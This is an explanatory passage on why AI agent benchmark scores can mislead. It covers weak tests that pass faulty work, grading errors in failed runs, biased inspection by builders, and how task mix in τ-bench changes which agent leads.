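A passing score doesn't prove that the work is correct. Zhu and colleagues cite research that strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and found that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong. *TestJack* (2026) automates this kind of inspection with two AI agents. One reads a passing run and writes new tests to demonstrate any faults it finds, and the other checks those tests against the task's instructions.

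Inspectors should read failed runs too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that had scored zero, to separate the agents' own failures from grading errors and broken tasks. Reading runs also led to corrections to CORE-Bench.

Choosing which runs to inspect can also bias results. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of tasks correctly, and the grader wrongly rejects a tenth of each agent's correct work, but different grading errors affect each agent. Both score 54%. If the builders investigate only their own agent's failures and fix the grading errors they find, their agent will score 60% and the other will still score 54%. Each fix is correct, but together they give the builders' agent a six-point advantage. The builders could avoid this by inspecting the same number of runs from each agent without knowing which agent produced them.

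### A sound grader and an unrepresentative mix of tasks

Repairing the grader doesn't change the mix of tasks. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible, compared with 6% of the retail tasks. Suppose a repaired grader passes an agent on an impossible task only if the agent checks the rules and correctly explains the refusal. If, hypothetically, agent A scored 20 points higher than agent B on impossible tasks and 5 points lower on all others, A would lead by 4.5 points on the airline tasks overall and trail by 3.5 points on the retail tasks.

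On the airline mix, agent A leads overall by 0.38 × 20 − 0.62 × 5 = 4.5 points, but on the retail mix it trails by 3.5 points. The grader makes no mistakes in either case. To know which agent would serve its customers better, a company would need to know how often they make impossible requests, which an audit of the tasks or the grader cannot measure.
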